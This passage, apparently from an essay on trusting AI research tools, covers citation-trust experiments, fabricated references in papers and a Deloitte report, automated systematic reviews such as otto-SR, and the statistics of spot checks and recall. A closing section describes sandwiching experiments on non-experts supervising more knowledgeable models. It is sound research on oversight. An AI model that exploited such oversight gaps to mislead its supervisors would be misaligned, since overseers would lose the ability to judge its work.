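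Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a physician has 100 questions outside their field. They phone a specialist about 20, who answers 19 correctly, and answer the other 80 from memory, getting 48 right, for a total of 67. If a tool that is right 85% of the time replaces memory on the 80 questions, the total rises to 87. If the tool also replaces the phone calls, the total is 85, which is still far better than 67.

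The calls may matter more than this suggests, because physicians presumably phone about the hardest questions. If the tool gets only half of those 20 right, giving up the calls would mean nine fewer correct answers. So physicians gain most if they use the tool where they would otherwise have guessed and keep phoning colleagues about difficult cases. Rodman similarly uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but turns to a general-purpose model rather than a colleague for a tricky case.

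These figures don't measure whether patients do better, and Ghassemi thinks there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves their outcomes. Rodman replies that nobody expects a reference work to improve outcomes by itself. That is a fair reply when doctors are looking up drug doses, but it is less convincing for doctors like Long, who now treats the app as "a consultant, a thought partner".

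### Younger doctors

Early-career doctors use OpenEvidence most heavily, and they are still building the knowledge they would need to catch its mistakes. In the JAMA study, physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. For residents and fellows, the figure was 1.84 times. The editorial asks whether reading ready-made summaries strengthens young doctors' learning or lets them skip the effort that develops clinical reasoning.

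Bihorac connects this with an experiment at University College London. Scarampi, Sachdeva and colleagues scanned the brains of 36 young adults who had looked at sets of pictures. They told the participants to remember the pictures, forget them, or expect a reminder at the test. A computer model trained to tell remembering from forgetting classified 76% of the "reminder" cases as forgetting. The researchers consider this a sensible use of limited memory, since there is little point in memorizing what a reliable source already holds.

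Forgetting a picture for a few seconds, as in the experiment, is very different from failing to learn cardiology, and a resident who often looks up a drug interaction may well come to remember it. Doctors also relied on reference books long before AI, but they usually had to work out for themselves how a book's advice applied to the patient. OpenEvidence can take the patient's details and do much of that work for them.

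If residents learn less, the loss will be hard to notice while the tool is available, because their answers will still look good. Bihorac suggests testing residents without the tool on the same problems at the start and end of their training, and recording how often they check its answers as they come to trust it. It would help to compare them with residents who have to write down their own answer before they open the tool.

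## Citations as a reason to trust

Most AI research tools now attach references to their answers, and readers can see these even when they have no time to open the papers. The self-described AI skeptic in Mississippi found OpenEvidence's references reassuring.

Trusting a text because it cites sources is reasonable when a person wrote the references. Anyone with a search engine can expose an author who invents a paper, so a reference suggests that the author at least looked the paper up. A language model faces no such risk and can write a convincing reference without looking anything up. How far citations can guide trust in AI answers therefore depends on whether readers respond to what is cited or only to the presence of citations.

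### The experiment with random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked GPT-4 ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each answer, which was at most three sentences long, from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers replaced the relevant web addresses with ones from other participants' questions.

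Each citation appeared only as a numeral, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. The researchers found the relevant citations by putting GPT-4's finished answer into a Google search and taking the top results, so even these were not the sources of the answer.

Participants rated answers 7.73 on average with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, so the first citation seems to account for nearly all of the increase. Participants rated answers with random citations about 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones.

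Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. The increase was small, between 0.1 and 0.3 points depending on how one reads their regression. They also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. On its own, the experiment is weak evidence that random citations raise trust.

A much larger experiment supports this finding. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults the answers that Google's AI gave to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were real. The effect was larger for people with less education, so professionals may be somewhat less susceptible. But none of the questions came from a specialist literature, where even an educated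 reader would struggle to tell a plausible fake title from a real one.

### Why people who check trust less

Ding and colleagues also recorded whether participants hovered over the numerals. Participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, and they gave those answers lower ratings than the rest.

This doesn't show that checking causes distrust, because participants chose which answers to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its sources. Ding and colleagues had predicted the result from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to refrain from monitoring them.

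A hypothetical example shows how large a gap this can produce even when checking never changes a rating. Suppose readers find 20 of 100 answers doubtful and rate them 6, while the other 80 look fine and they rate those 8. If they check half of the doubtful answers and 5% of the others, the 14 checked answers average 6.6 and the 86 unchecked ones average 7.8.

To find out whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to choose at random which answers participants must check. Checking may not lower trust by much, since people in the experiment who hovered over a random citation did not rate the next few answers significantly lower. That is odd, because an irrelevant source should lower trust in the system that supplied it. Perhaps many participants couldn't tell from a web address that the page was irrelevant.

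The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues also suggests that people check the evidence because they already distrust the AI. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29), and one of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

### Evidence beside the answer

In that experiment, Warren and colleagues placed two documents next to each of the AI's eight verdicts, and participants could open them without leaving the page. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite gave people links to outside websites, and between 10% and 28% clicked. Convenience probably explains much of the difference, but participants in this experiment also had up to five minutes for each claim and a task that called for checking.

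Everyone could read the documents, and the researchers varied only the explanation that came with the verdict. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
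| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The groups differed in how often they used the verdicts, but this could be chance. All three used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. This is much better than in the hotel-review experiment, where people stuck with their own first answers about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. The documents are the most likely reason, and participants named them as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. However, every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Participants read less of the evidence when they had an explanation to read instead.

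Participants still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though the evidence was one click away. Their task was also easier than a professional's, because they had two documents to read instead of a dozen papers and could choose "do more research" without having to do it. The researchers had hidden who wrote the documents, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A doctor who can't judge a trial's methods might easily do the same.

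### What can be wrong with a citation

Suppose the rheumatologist's summary states that the heart-failure drug reduces deaths in people over eighty, and cites one trial. The trial may not exist. It may have enrolled patients in their sixties, so it doesn't support the claim. Or it may support the claim while five other trials found no effect on deaths. The citation is then unrepresentative, and reading the paper carefully would only make the rheumatologist more confident in a wrong conclusion.

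Human authors were making the two subtler mistakes long before language models. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short 1980 letter, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. In 2017, Leung and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of these citations mentioned that the letter covered only patients in hospital. Anyone who looked up the letter and read it would have seen the restriction.

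Much of the public worry about AI citations, like the audit of OpenEvidence's references, concerns papers that don't exist, probably because that fault is embarrassing and easy to prove.

### How carefully researchers check references

Researchers who publish papers should be better at checking references than almost anyone. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how many invalid references these researchers miss. They collected 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Their software compared the titles of 2.2 million references with databases and web searches, and flagged 2,530 it couldn't match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for these by hand.

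More than half of the flagged references were real papers, and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. The team could not trace 603 of them, and the other 136 had serious errors such as a wrong title. At least one invalid reference appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07%. About one in 3,000 references was invalid.

The share of affected papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI agents writing whole sections of papers caused the rise, but acknowledge that the timing alone doesn't establish this. Some of the errors have other causes. Sixteen papers cite a well-known article under a title it never had, probably because the "cite" button on a popular website supplied the wrong one.

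The rate is still far lower than language models produce without help. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, all from 2025 or slightly earlier, to list papers in various fields, between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid. Either few authors asked models for references in this way or most removed the invented ones.

The group's survey of 94 researchers suggests that many check whether a paper exists. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 65 said they always look up a reference that an AI gives them, even if it seems perfect. But only 48 of 84 respondents said they always verify that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it, and 38 of 84 would cite a paper from its title or abstract if they couldn't get the full text. Thirteen of the 75 AI users had cited a paper suggested by an AI without reading it in full. People tend to exaggerate their diligence, so the real figures are probably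 worse.

The survey also found that 39 of the 94 respondents had copied reference data from the internet without checking it. Xu and colleagues present this as a current practice, but the question was whether respondents had *ever* done so, and 26 of the 39 answered "rarely".

Peer reviewers are supposed to catch errors that authors miss. Of the 30 respondents who had recently reviewed for top conferences, seven said they checked the references carefully, 18 skimmed them and five did not look. Because the sample is small, the share of all such reviewers who don't check carefully could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%.

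Fang and colleagues asked 203 reviewers what makes it hard to verify that a citation supports a claim. Lack of time was the most common answer (88%), followed by difficulty finding the relevant passage (63%), and 43% mentioned unfamiliarity with the field. One reviewer said that without deep knowledge of a field, "90% of the citations can't be verified." The reviewers were professional researchers judging work close to their own, so a rheumatologist reading about heart failure is unlikely to do better.

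In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 86 of the 94 researchers held authors primarily responsible for checking that references are genuine. A reader may then trust a reference because a reviewer approved the paper, while the reviewer trusted it because the author included it. Their agreement may go back to one person, as with Goldman's guru and followers, and that person might have copied the reference from an AI.

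### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000 to review the computer system used to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. According to the Department of Finance, Deloitte was to compare the system's code with the law and government policy.

DEWR published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then alerted the media that it was full of fabricated references. The report cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to the Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025).

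A corrected version came out in October. Accounting Times reported that in this version Deloitte disclosed its use of a tool based on GPT-4o, which DEWR had licensed. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. In a letter to the head of the department, Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed further corrections in February 2026.

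A person spending two minutes on each reference could look up a hundred in little more than three hours. That would have cost almost nothing compared with the fee and required no knowledge of welfare law. Yet neither Deloitte nor the department caught the invented papers before publication. Three of the researchers who ran the random-citation experiment worked for Deloitte's American firm, so Deloitte also had staff who knew how readers respond to references.

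Deloitte said the mistakes did not affect its findings, and the department said the recommendations had not changed. This may well be true, because the review depended mainly on inspecting a computer system. But if Deloitte could remove the references without changing any conclusion, the references had not been supporting the conclusions, and a reader who took them as evidence of thorough research was mistaken about what the report was based on.

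Similar allegations followed the refund. In November 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described allegations that a healthcare report for a Canadian province put real researchers' names on studies that don't exist. Eleven months later, Western Australia was also seeking its money back, after a Deloitte report on universities turned out to contain fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

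### What a spot check can show

A reader who can't check every citation in a tool's answers can check a random sample. Suppose they check 20 citations and find nothing wrong. If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 0.139. So at 95% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one citation in seven.

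| Citations checked, all correct | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 400 | 0.75% |

The last row applies to Xu and colleagues, who checked 400 of the references their software had passed and found no invalid ones. The rate of invalid references among those passed could still be as high as 0.75%. In 2.2 million references, that would be about 16,000, more than twenty times their count of invalid references. They rightly describe that count as a likely lower bound.

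The limit is a little tighter for a reader judging a single answer. If three of an answer's 33 references are wrong, a random check of 20 will miss all three about 5% of the time. A reader who finds no errors in 20 random checks can therefore be fairly sure that no more than three of the 33 are wrong.

Finding an invalid reference is much more informative than finding none, because invalid references tend to come in groups. If the 739 in the conference papers had been scattered at random, about five papers would have contained two or more, but Xu and colleagues found 68. Someone who finds one invented reference should therefore check all the others before relying on the document.

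Checking a sample of citations tests only for the fault the reader looked for, so finding that 20 cited papers exist doesn't show that they support the sentences that cite them. The sample also has to be random, because a reader who checks only the suspicious citations learns little about the plausible ones.

Checking a sample of a summary's citations cannot reveal which studies it left out, however large the sample. If 12 trials of a drug found a benefit and eight did not, a summary that cites only the 12 and reports each correctly will pass every check of its citations. To estimate how much is missing, someone has to start from a separate list of relevant studies and count how many the tool found, which is how researchers test automated systematic reviews.

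## Automated systematic reviews: testing the method instead of the answer

Readers can sometimes judge how an answer was reached even when they can't judge the answer itself. The rheumatologist can't tell which trials are missing from an AI's summary. But a systematic review of the same drug would report where the reviewers searched for trials and why they excluded some.

### How a systematic review works

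Reviewers first decide which patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes the review will cover. They search several databases and trial registries, which can return thousands of papers. Two people usually screen these separately, first by title and abstract, then by reading the full text of those that remain. The reviewers extract the numbers they need from each eligible study and judge how much its design could have biased its result.

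If the studies are similar enough, the authors pool the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose one trial found that a drug reduced hospital admissions by 20%, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance may have shifted the result) of 10 points, and a larger trial found a 5% reduction, with a standard error of 5 points. Each trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, so the larger trial counts four times as much. The pooled reduction is (20 + 4 × 5) / 5, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 17%. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant.

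Authors write most of these choices into a protocol before they start. Suppose 12 of 20 trials found a benefit, and the authors count only trials that lasted at least a year, which removes six of the eight unfavourable ones. That might be a good rule, and a rheumatologist may not know enough cardiology to judge it. But anyone can look up whether the rule was in the protocol or was added after the authors had seen its effect. This protection is incomplete, since authors who already know the main trials can write a protocol that suits them.

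The GRADE Working Group (2026), which maintains the framework for rating evidence, suggests questions that a reader can ask about a review without opening the studies it covers. They include whether the authors searched in the right places, whether there is a protocol to consult, whether it is clear why they excluded certain studies, and whether they managed their conflicts of interest properly. The answers are indirect evidence, like the answers to Goldman's questions about an expert's credentials and interests, but they concern the particular review rather than its authors' general standing.

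A chatbot's summary usually gives readers no method to question. Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's chief executive, writes in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that chatbots retrieve information from the internet, but not systematically. If an AI can be made to follow a written method, though, outsiders can test each step separately.

### The otto-SR study

Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues report such a test in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in June 2025. Their system, otto-SR, used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 to screen papers and o3-mini-high to extract data. Users upload the list of papers from a database search, and the system does both steps automatically.

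The team tested screening on 32,357 citations from five published reviews and extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Graduate-level researchers did the same tasks for comparison.

| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible papers rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The AI missed about 3% of eligible studies and the humans about 18%, while both let through a similar share of ineligible papers. When extracting data, the AI got 6.9% of 4,495 data points wrong, a higher rate than its 3% for missed studies. That is about 310 errors, or roughly six for every ten studies, though the human error rate would have produced about 910.

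The team also had otto-SR judge the risk of bias in 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.98 against the reference judgments for randomized trials and 0.95 using a tool for assessing observational studies, but only 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. The team did not have human reviewers do the same task for comparison.

These results depend on who decided which answers were right. For screening, the standard was the original review teams' decisions, so the test measures agreement with experts, as the Watson studies did. It is a better test of this kind because the original teams had applied explicit criteria to the full texts. Still, if a team had wrongly excluded a study and otto-SR kept it, that counted as an error by otto-SR.

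Careful people also disagree about which papers are eligible. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a test of a newer screening system, two annotators labelled 87 biomedical papers without seeing the AI's decisions. The AI agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. On 90 papers about human-computer interaction, the AI agreed with one annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other, and with the other annotator less.

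The human researchers in the otto-SR study may have been a weak comparison. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies. In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao describes the human workflow in the otto-SR test as "dual", meaning that a second screener is supposed to catch what the first misses, yet it missed 18% of relevant studies. The two figures come from different reviews and may not cover the same steps, but they suggest that an experienced team would have narrowed the gap between the human researchers and otto-SR.

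### Rerunning twelve Cochrane reviews

The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. From 146,276 citations, the system identified 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Cao (2025) gives a slightly different count on the project's website, where the system found all 64 original studies and 54 more. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches ended, in which case leaving them out was not a mistake.

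The preprint reports that otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. By the most common way of calculating quartiles, that range means nine reviews lost no studies and the other three lost at least one each. This is still a very good result, but it is hard to reconcile with the website's figure of 64 out of 64.

Of the 12 reviews, two gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. A result can cross the threshold even when the evidence has barely changed. In the earlier example, adding a third trial that found a 10% reduction, with a standard error of 5 points, would raise the pooled estimate only from 8% to 9%. But the confidence interval would shrink to between about 2% and 15%, making the result significant. A doctor would want to know how much the estimates changed, and whether any of the three changes would affect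 what a patient should take.

People helped to produce these three results. Two reviewers checked every discrepancy before the data were used in the new analyses. They probably had many ineligible papers to remove. If otto-SR had let these through at the same 2.1% rate as in the first test, it would have kept about 3,000 of them alongside the 114 eligible ones. The actual rate may have been lower, but when so few papers are eligible, even a very accurate screener keeps ineligible ones that someone has to remove. The website and the conference abstract describe the system's performance as "superhuman", but the preprint's revised abstract uses "high", which better fits a process with this much human checking.

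Justin Clark, who works on review automation at Bond University in Australia, told Nature that his excitement faded when he saw that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review". *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes the interview, in which Clark said the system left others to design the review, search for studies, judge bias, analyse the data and write up. The revised preprint adds bias assessment. Of these tasks, the search matters most for omissions, because otto-SR cannot find a trial missing from the list it receives.

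Outsiders have also had little chance to test the system. The librarian who wrote UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* entry could not get access to assess the system, and the entry still lists it as unreleased in 2026. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a rival system, criticizes the otto-SR team for using a language model to grade results and giving no cost data, but concedes that its own system has not been validated to the same standard. The problem extends well beyond otto-SR. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, which Cao co-wrote with Lai, Sousa-Pinto and others, found that studies of such tools rarely report safeguards that anyone can verify.

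### What Cochrane and its allies allow

In November 2025 Cochrane published a joint position on AI with three other organisations that produce evidence reviews: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng and colleagues write that review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. The authors remain responsible for everything in the review, and humans must oversee the AI's work. Authors must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study is eligible, and disclose any interest they have in the tool.

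Farhad Shokraneh, a systematic review specialist at Oxford and Bristol, complained in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that the guidance tells people what to do "without telling them how to do it".

New guidance in March 2026 partly answered this. It is part of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a project whose aims the four organisations support. The part that Cochrane reproduced sorts uses of AI into five categories, by task and type of tool. Review authors may use some outputs directly. They must read and correct others in full, and for a third group they must test the tool within the review before relying on it. Some outputs are suitable only for exploring ideas or supplementing established methods, and some are not acceptable at all.

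AI agents that run their own searches, such as Elicit and Undermind, are acceptable for getting a sense of the literature early on but not for the formal search. According to the guidance, this is because they depend heavily on which data sources they can reach. A professional who asks such an agent what the research shows is therefore relying on it for the search, which review authors are not allowed to hand over to it.

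Testing a tool within the review is sensible, but it takes more work than it may seem. Suppose a search returns 5,000 papers, 50 of them eligible. If the authors screen a random 500 themselves, they should find about five eligible papers to test the AI on. Even if the AI kept all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of the eligible studies, by the same arithmetic as for spot checks of citations.

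Cochrane's experience has been less encouraging than the otto-SR results. Its editor-in-chief wrote in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that the tools it had evaluated were far from ready for mainstream use, and that each review had so far taken longer with them than by hand. Both the tools and their users needed long training before the results became reliable. The editor also worried that most tools belong to private companies and are closed to inspection, so nobody can check whether one tends to include trials that favour a particular drug company.

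Many existing evaluations come from the tools' own developers, Knowledgespeak noted in its report on a Cochrane study designed to be independent. Cochrane selected Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for the study from 48 submissions and expected results in the latter part of 2026.

### Whether people use the checkpoints

Human oversight protects a review only if people check the work. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe a review system they built, CoSLR, which requires the researcher to approve each stage before it starts the next. They surveyed 63 people who had used it briefly, including postgraduate students, researchers and industry professionals, and 22 (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking.

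With 63 participants, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half. The survey also measured trust, not reliance. Some of the 22 might check more carefully if their own name were on the paper, and some of the other 41 might approve a long report late on a Friday without reading it. Even so, requiring people to click "approve" doesn't ensure that they read what they are approving, and a later reader of the review will see only that a human approved every stage.

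*From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight researchers who use AI regularly. None of them seems to have trusted a language model to write a literature review on its own, and one said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." But that person checked the output by pasting each paper's title into Google Scholar, which catches invented papers but not omissions.

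*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people who work with evidence from animal experiments. They valued AI for finding and screening studies and extracting their data, but were warier of letting it interpret the studies or judge their quality. The otto-SR results give some support for using AI in screening and extraction, but less for using it to find studies, since otto-SR started from a search that had already been done.

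### Summaries without a protocol

Most professionals ask an AI an open question rather than request a systematic review, and the AI decides what to search for, which papers matter and what to report about them.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 63 recent papers, mostly in computer science. The researchers gave each system a paper's abstract, asked it to write the related work section, and compared the result with the paper's own section. OpenAI's DeepResearch, one of the stronger systems, cited only 18.7% of the references that the researchers classed as important and covered 39.2% of the essential facts.

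No system scored above 31% overall, but that score is a geometric mean of seven measures, so one very low result pulls it down sharply. A system with 60% on six measures and 1% on the seventh would get about 33%. The coverage figure is more informative, but authors choose which related work to cite partly by taste, and another expert might have picked a different list. A system that missed four-fifths of one expert's important references has therefore not necessarily missed four-fifths of the important research. These systems also date from 2025, and current ones may well find much more.

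An AI can find the right papers and still choose badly among them. The blog post *The 52.7% Problem* (2026) describes MetaSyn, a benchmark built from 442 published reviews and their eligibility criteria. The researchers added decoys that look relevant but break the criteria. Searches could retrieve up to 90.9% of the correct studies, but the AI agents were unreliable at selecting them.

It is risky to ask a model whether its own summary left out anything important, because language models tend to prefer their own output, as GPT-5.5 did when it judged answers for Feng and colleagues.

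A summary can also include the right studies but give them the wrong weight. A rheumatologist reading about heart failure would have trouble noticing that a summary spent two paragraphs on a minor trial and half a sentence on the decisive one. Counting the studies the AI found won't reveal this, but a non-specialist can at least do it.

### Testing with studies known in advance

The simplest way to estimate omissions is to start with a list of studies the AI ought to find, ask it the question without mentioning them, and count how many it cites. The share it finds is its recall. If a cardiologist gives the rheumatologist a list of 15 relevant trials, the rheumatologist only has to compare titles to see how many the AI cited. If it cited 12, its recall on that list is 80%.

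Fifteen trials is a small sample, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. A bigger problem is that the trials people know about tend to be the ones that are easy to find. Suppose there are 50 relevant trials, 30 well known and 20 obscure. If the AI finds 29 of the well-known trials and 11 of the obscure ones, its real recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A test that used only the well-known trials would estimate it at 97%.

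The list of studies in a published review is a convenient test of an AI's literature search, but the AI may find the review and copy its references. Copying is a good way to answer the question, but it doesn't test how the AI would do on a question nobody has reviewed. A cardiologist's private list of relevant trials is a fairer test, especially if it includes a few from small journals or registries.

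### Comparing two searches

Reviewers can also estimate how many studies the AI missed without a list of the right answers. Suppose the AI finds 40 eligible studies, and a medical librarian searches separately and finds 30. If 24 of the librarian's studies are also on the AI's list, the AI found 80% of them. If the librarian's studies are typical of all eligible studies, the AI found about 80% of those too, so the total is about 40 / 0.8, or 50, and the AI missed about 10.

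The general formula for estimating the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 studies. The two searches found 46 different studies between them, so about four more should exist that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The estimate is rough because the second search contained only 30 studies. The AI's recall could plausibly be from 61% to 92%, which would put the total between 46 (the number already found) and about 65. Someone also has to remove ineligible studies. If eight of the AI's 40 were ineligible, the estimated total would fall to 32 × 30 / 24, or 40, although the AI's estimated recall would still be 80%.

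The calculation assumes that a study the librarian found is no more likely than any other to be on the AI's list. This is often false, because trials in famous journals are easier for everybody to find than trials in regional ones. Suppose there are really 60 studies, half of them easy to find and half hard, and that within each half the two searches find studies independently.

| | Studies that exist | AI finds | Librarian finds | Both find, on average |
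|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21.6 |
| Hard to find | 30 | 13 | 6 | 2.6 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 30 | 24.2 |

The counts look nearly identical to before, so the estimate is again about 50 studies and 80% recall. But the AI has actually found 40 of 60 studies, or 67%.

The error is worse if both searches leave out the same part of the literature. Suppose that, besides these 60 studies, another 40 trials appeared only in Chinese-language journals or were never published, and neither the AI nor the librarian looked there. Those trials can't affect any of the three counts, so the estimate would still be 50 studies when 100 exist, and the AI's real recall would be 40%.

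Two AI tools that search the same database are therefore a poor pair, because their results will overlap heavily and the formula will overestimate recall. A librarian who starts from the AI's references and looks for similar papers creates the same problem. A better second search covers different databases, trial registries and other languages, and the librarian runs it before seeing the AI's list. But if that search deliberately concentrates on places the AI can't reach, the formula will underestimate the AI's recall.

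Researchers who compare screening methods face a similar difficulty. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), the list of eligible studies came partly from four of the workflows being compared, while later AI runs contributed nothing to it. A study that all four missed would not count against any of them, and a later run that found it would get no credit.

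Even a good estimate of how many studies are missing doesn't show whether they would change the result. If the AI's 40 studies find an average reduction in admissions of 10%, and the ten it missed find the same, the omission makes almost no difference. If those ten found no reduction, the average across all 50 is 8%, assuming equal weights. The six studies that only the librarian found give some indication of what the others might show. If their results are similar to those of the AI's 40, the results of the studies still missing probably are too, though six is a small sample. If most of the six found that the drug didn't work, the rheumatologist should doubt the summary even if its estimated recall is 80%.

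## Sandwiching: non-experts supervising a model that knows more

The rheumatologist can't count the studies an AI missed without a cardiologist's list or a librarian's second search, and so still needs help from someone who knows more. Many AI safety researchers worry about a future in which AI systems know more than every specialist, so that nobody can give this help. The problem of supervising such systems is called scalable oversight.

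Methods for supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors are hard to test when nobody can tell whether the model's answers are right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than one group of people and less than another. The first group would supervise the model, and the second would score the result. The design is known as sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups.

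### How the design works

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the three roles in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts understand the task and try to do it well, but they don't know enough to do it reliably or to judge the model's work. The model has most of the knowledge but doesn't reliably give the best answer it could. The experts can judge the work but take no part until the non-experts have finished.

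Cotra illustrates this with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with outdated studies, debunked ones and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people without medical training to get it to give only good advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They might ask each question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with reasonable evidence. Clinicians would then check the accepted answers.

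The non-experts were not allowed to use the medical literature because the method is meant for questions on which no expert could write a textbook. If they had used one, the experiment couldn't show whether they would have managed without it.

To succeed, the non-experts have to get the model to do about as well as it would under the experts' supervision, and they have to know when they have done so. They stop once they are convinced that the model is reliable, and they find out whether they were right only after stopping. A group that reached 90% accuracy but would have been just as convinced at 60% would not have found a method that people could use without experts.

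Such methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) acknowledges progress in limited settings but finds no documented case of a leading AI company using the methods in production.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, also ran the first test of the idea. Their model is long outdated, so its scores don't indicate how well current systems would do. The experiment is still worth studying because it shows how people questioned an AI that knew more than they did, and how hard it was to tell whether the questioning helped.

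Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions. One group had questions from MMLU, which draws largely on practice exams in subjects such as law and sociology. The other group had questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups could question the model in a chat window however they liked. Answer keys replaced the experts in judging the participants' answers.

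| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on its own, and much higher than people working alone. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people in each group. The researchers also dropped the best person from each group, because those two outperformed the model on their own and so didn't count as non-experts. That follows from the design, but it makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help.

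The exam group learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Participants found it useful to ask for definitions before the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time because the model tended to stick to its mistakes. In a dialogue about limits on subdividing farmland, one participant asked what the legal terms in the options meant and which of them fitted, then restarted the conversation and asked the whole question again. The model answered "negative covenant" both times, which was correct.

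Asking a model the same question twice can expose a guess, because a model that is guessing will often answer differently the second time. It is much less likely to expose a mistake the model is confident about, because both answers depend on the same training.

The story group had a better method because, unlike the exam group, they had a text to check against. They could ask the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, then search the story for it. In one dialogue the model quoted a passage that didn't contain the answer, which a participant could see by reading it.

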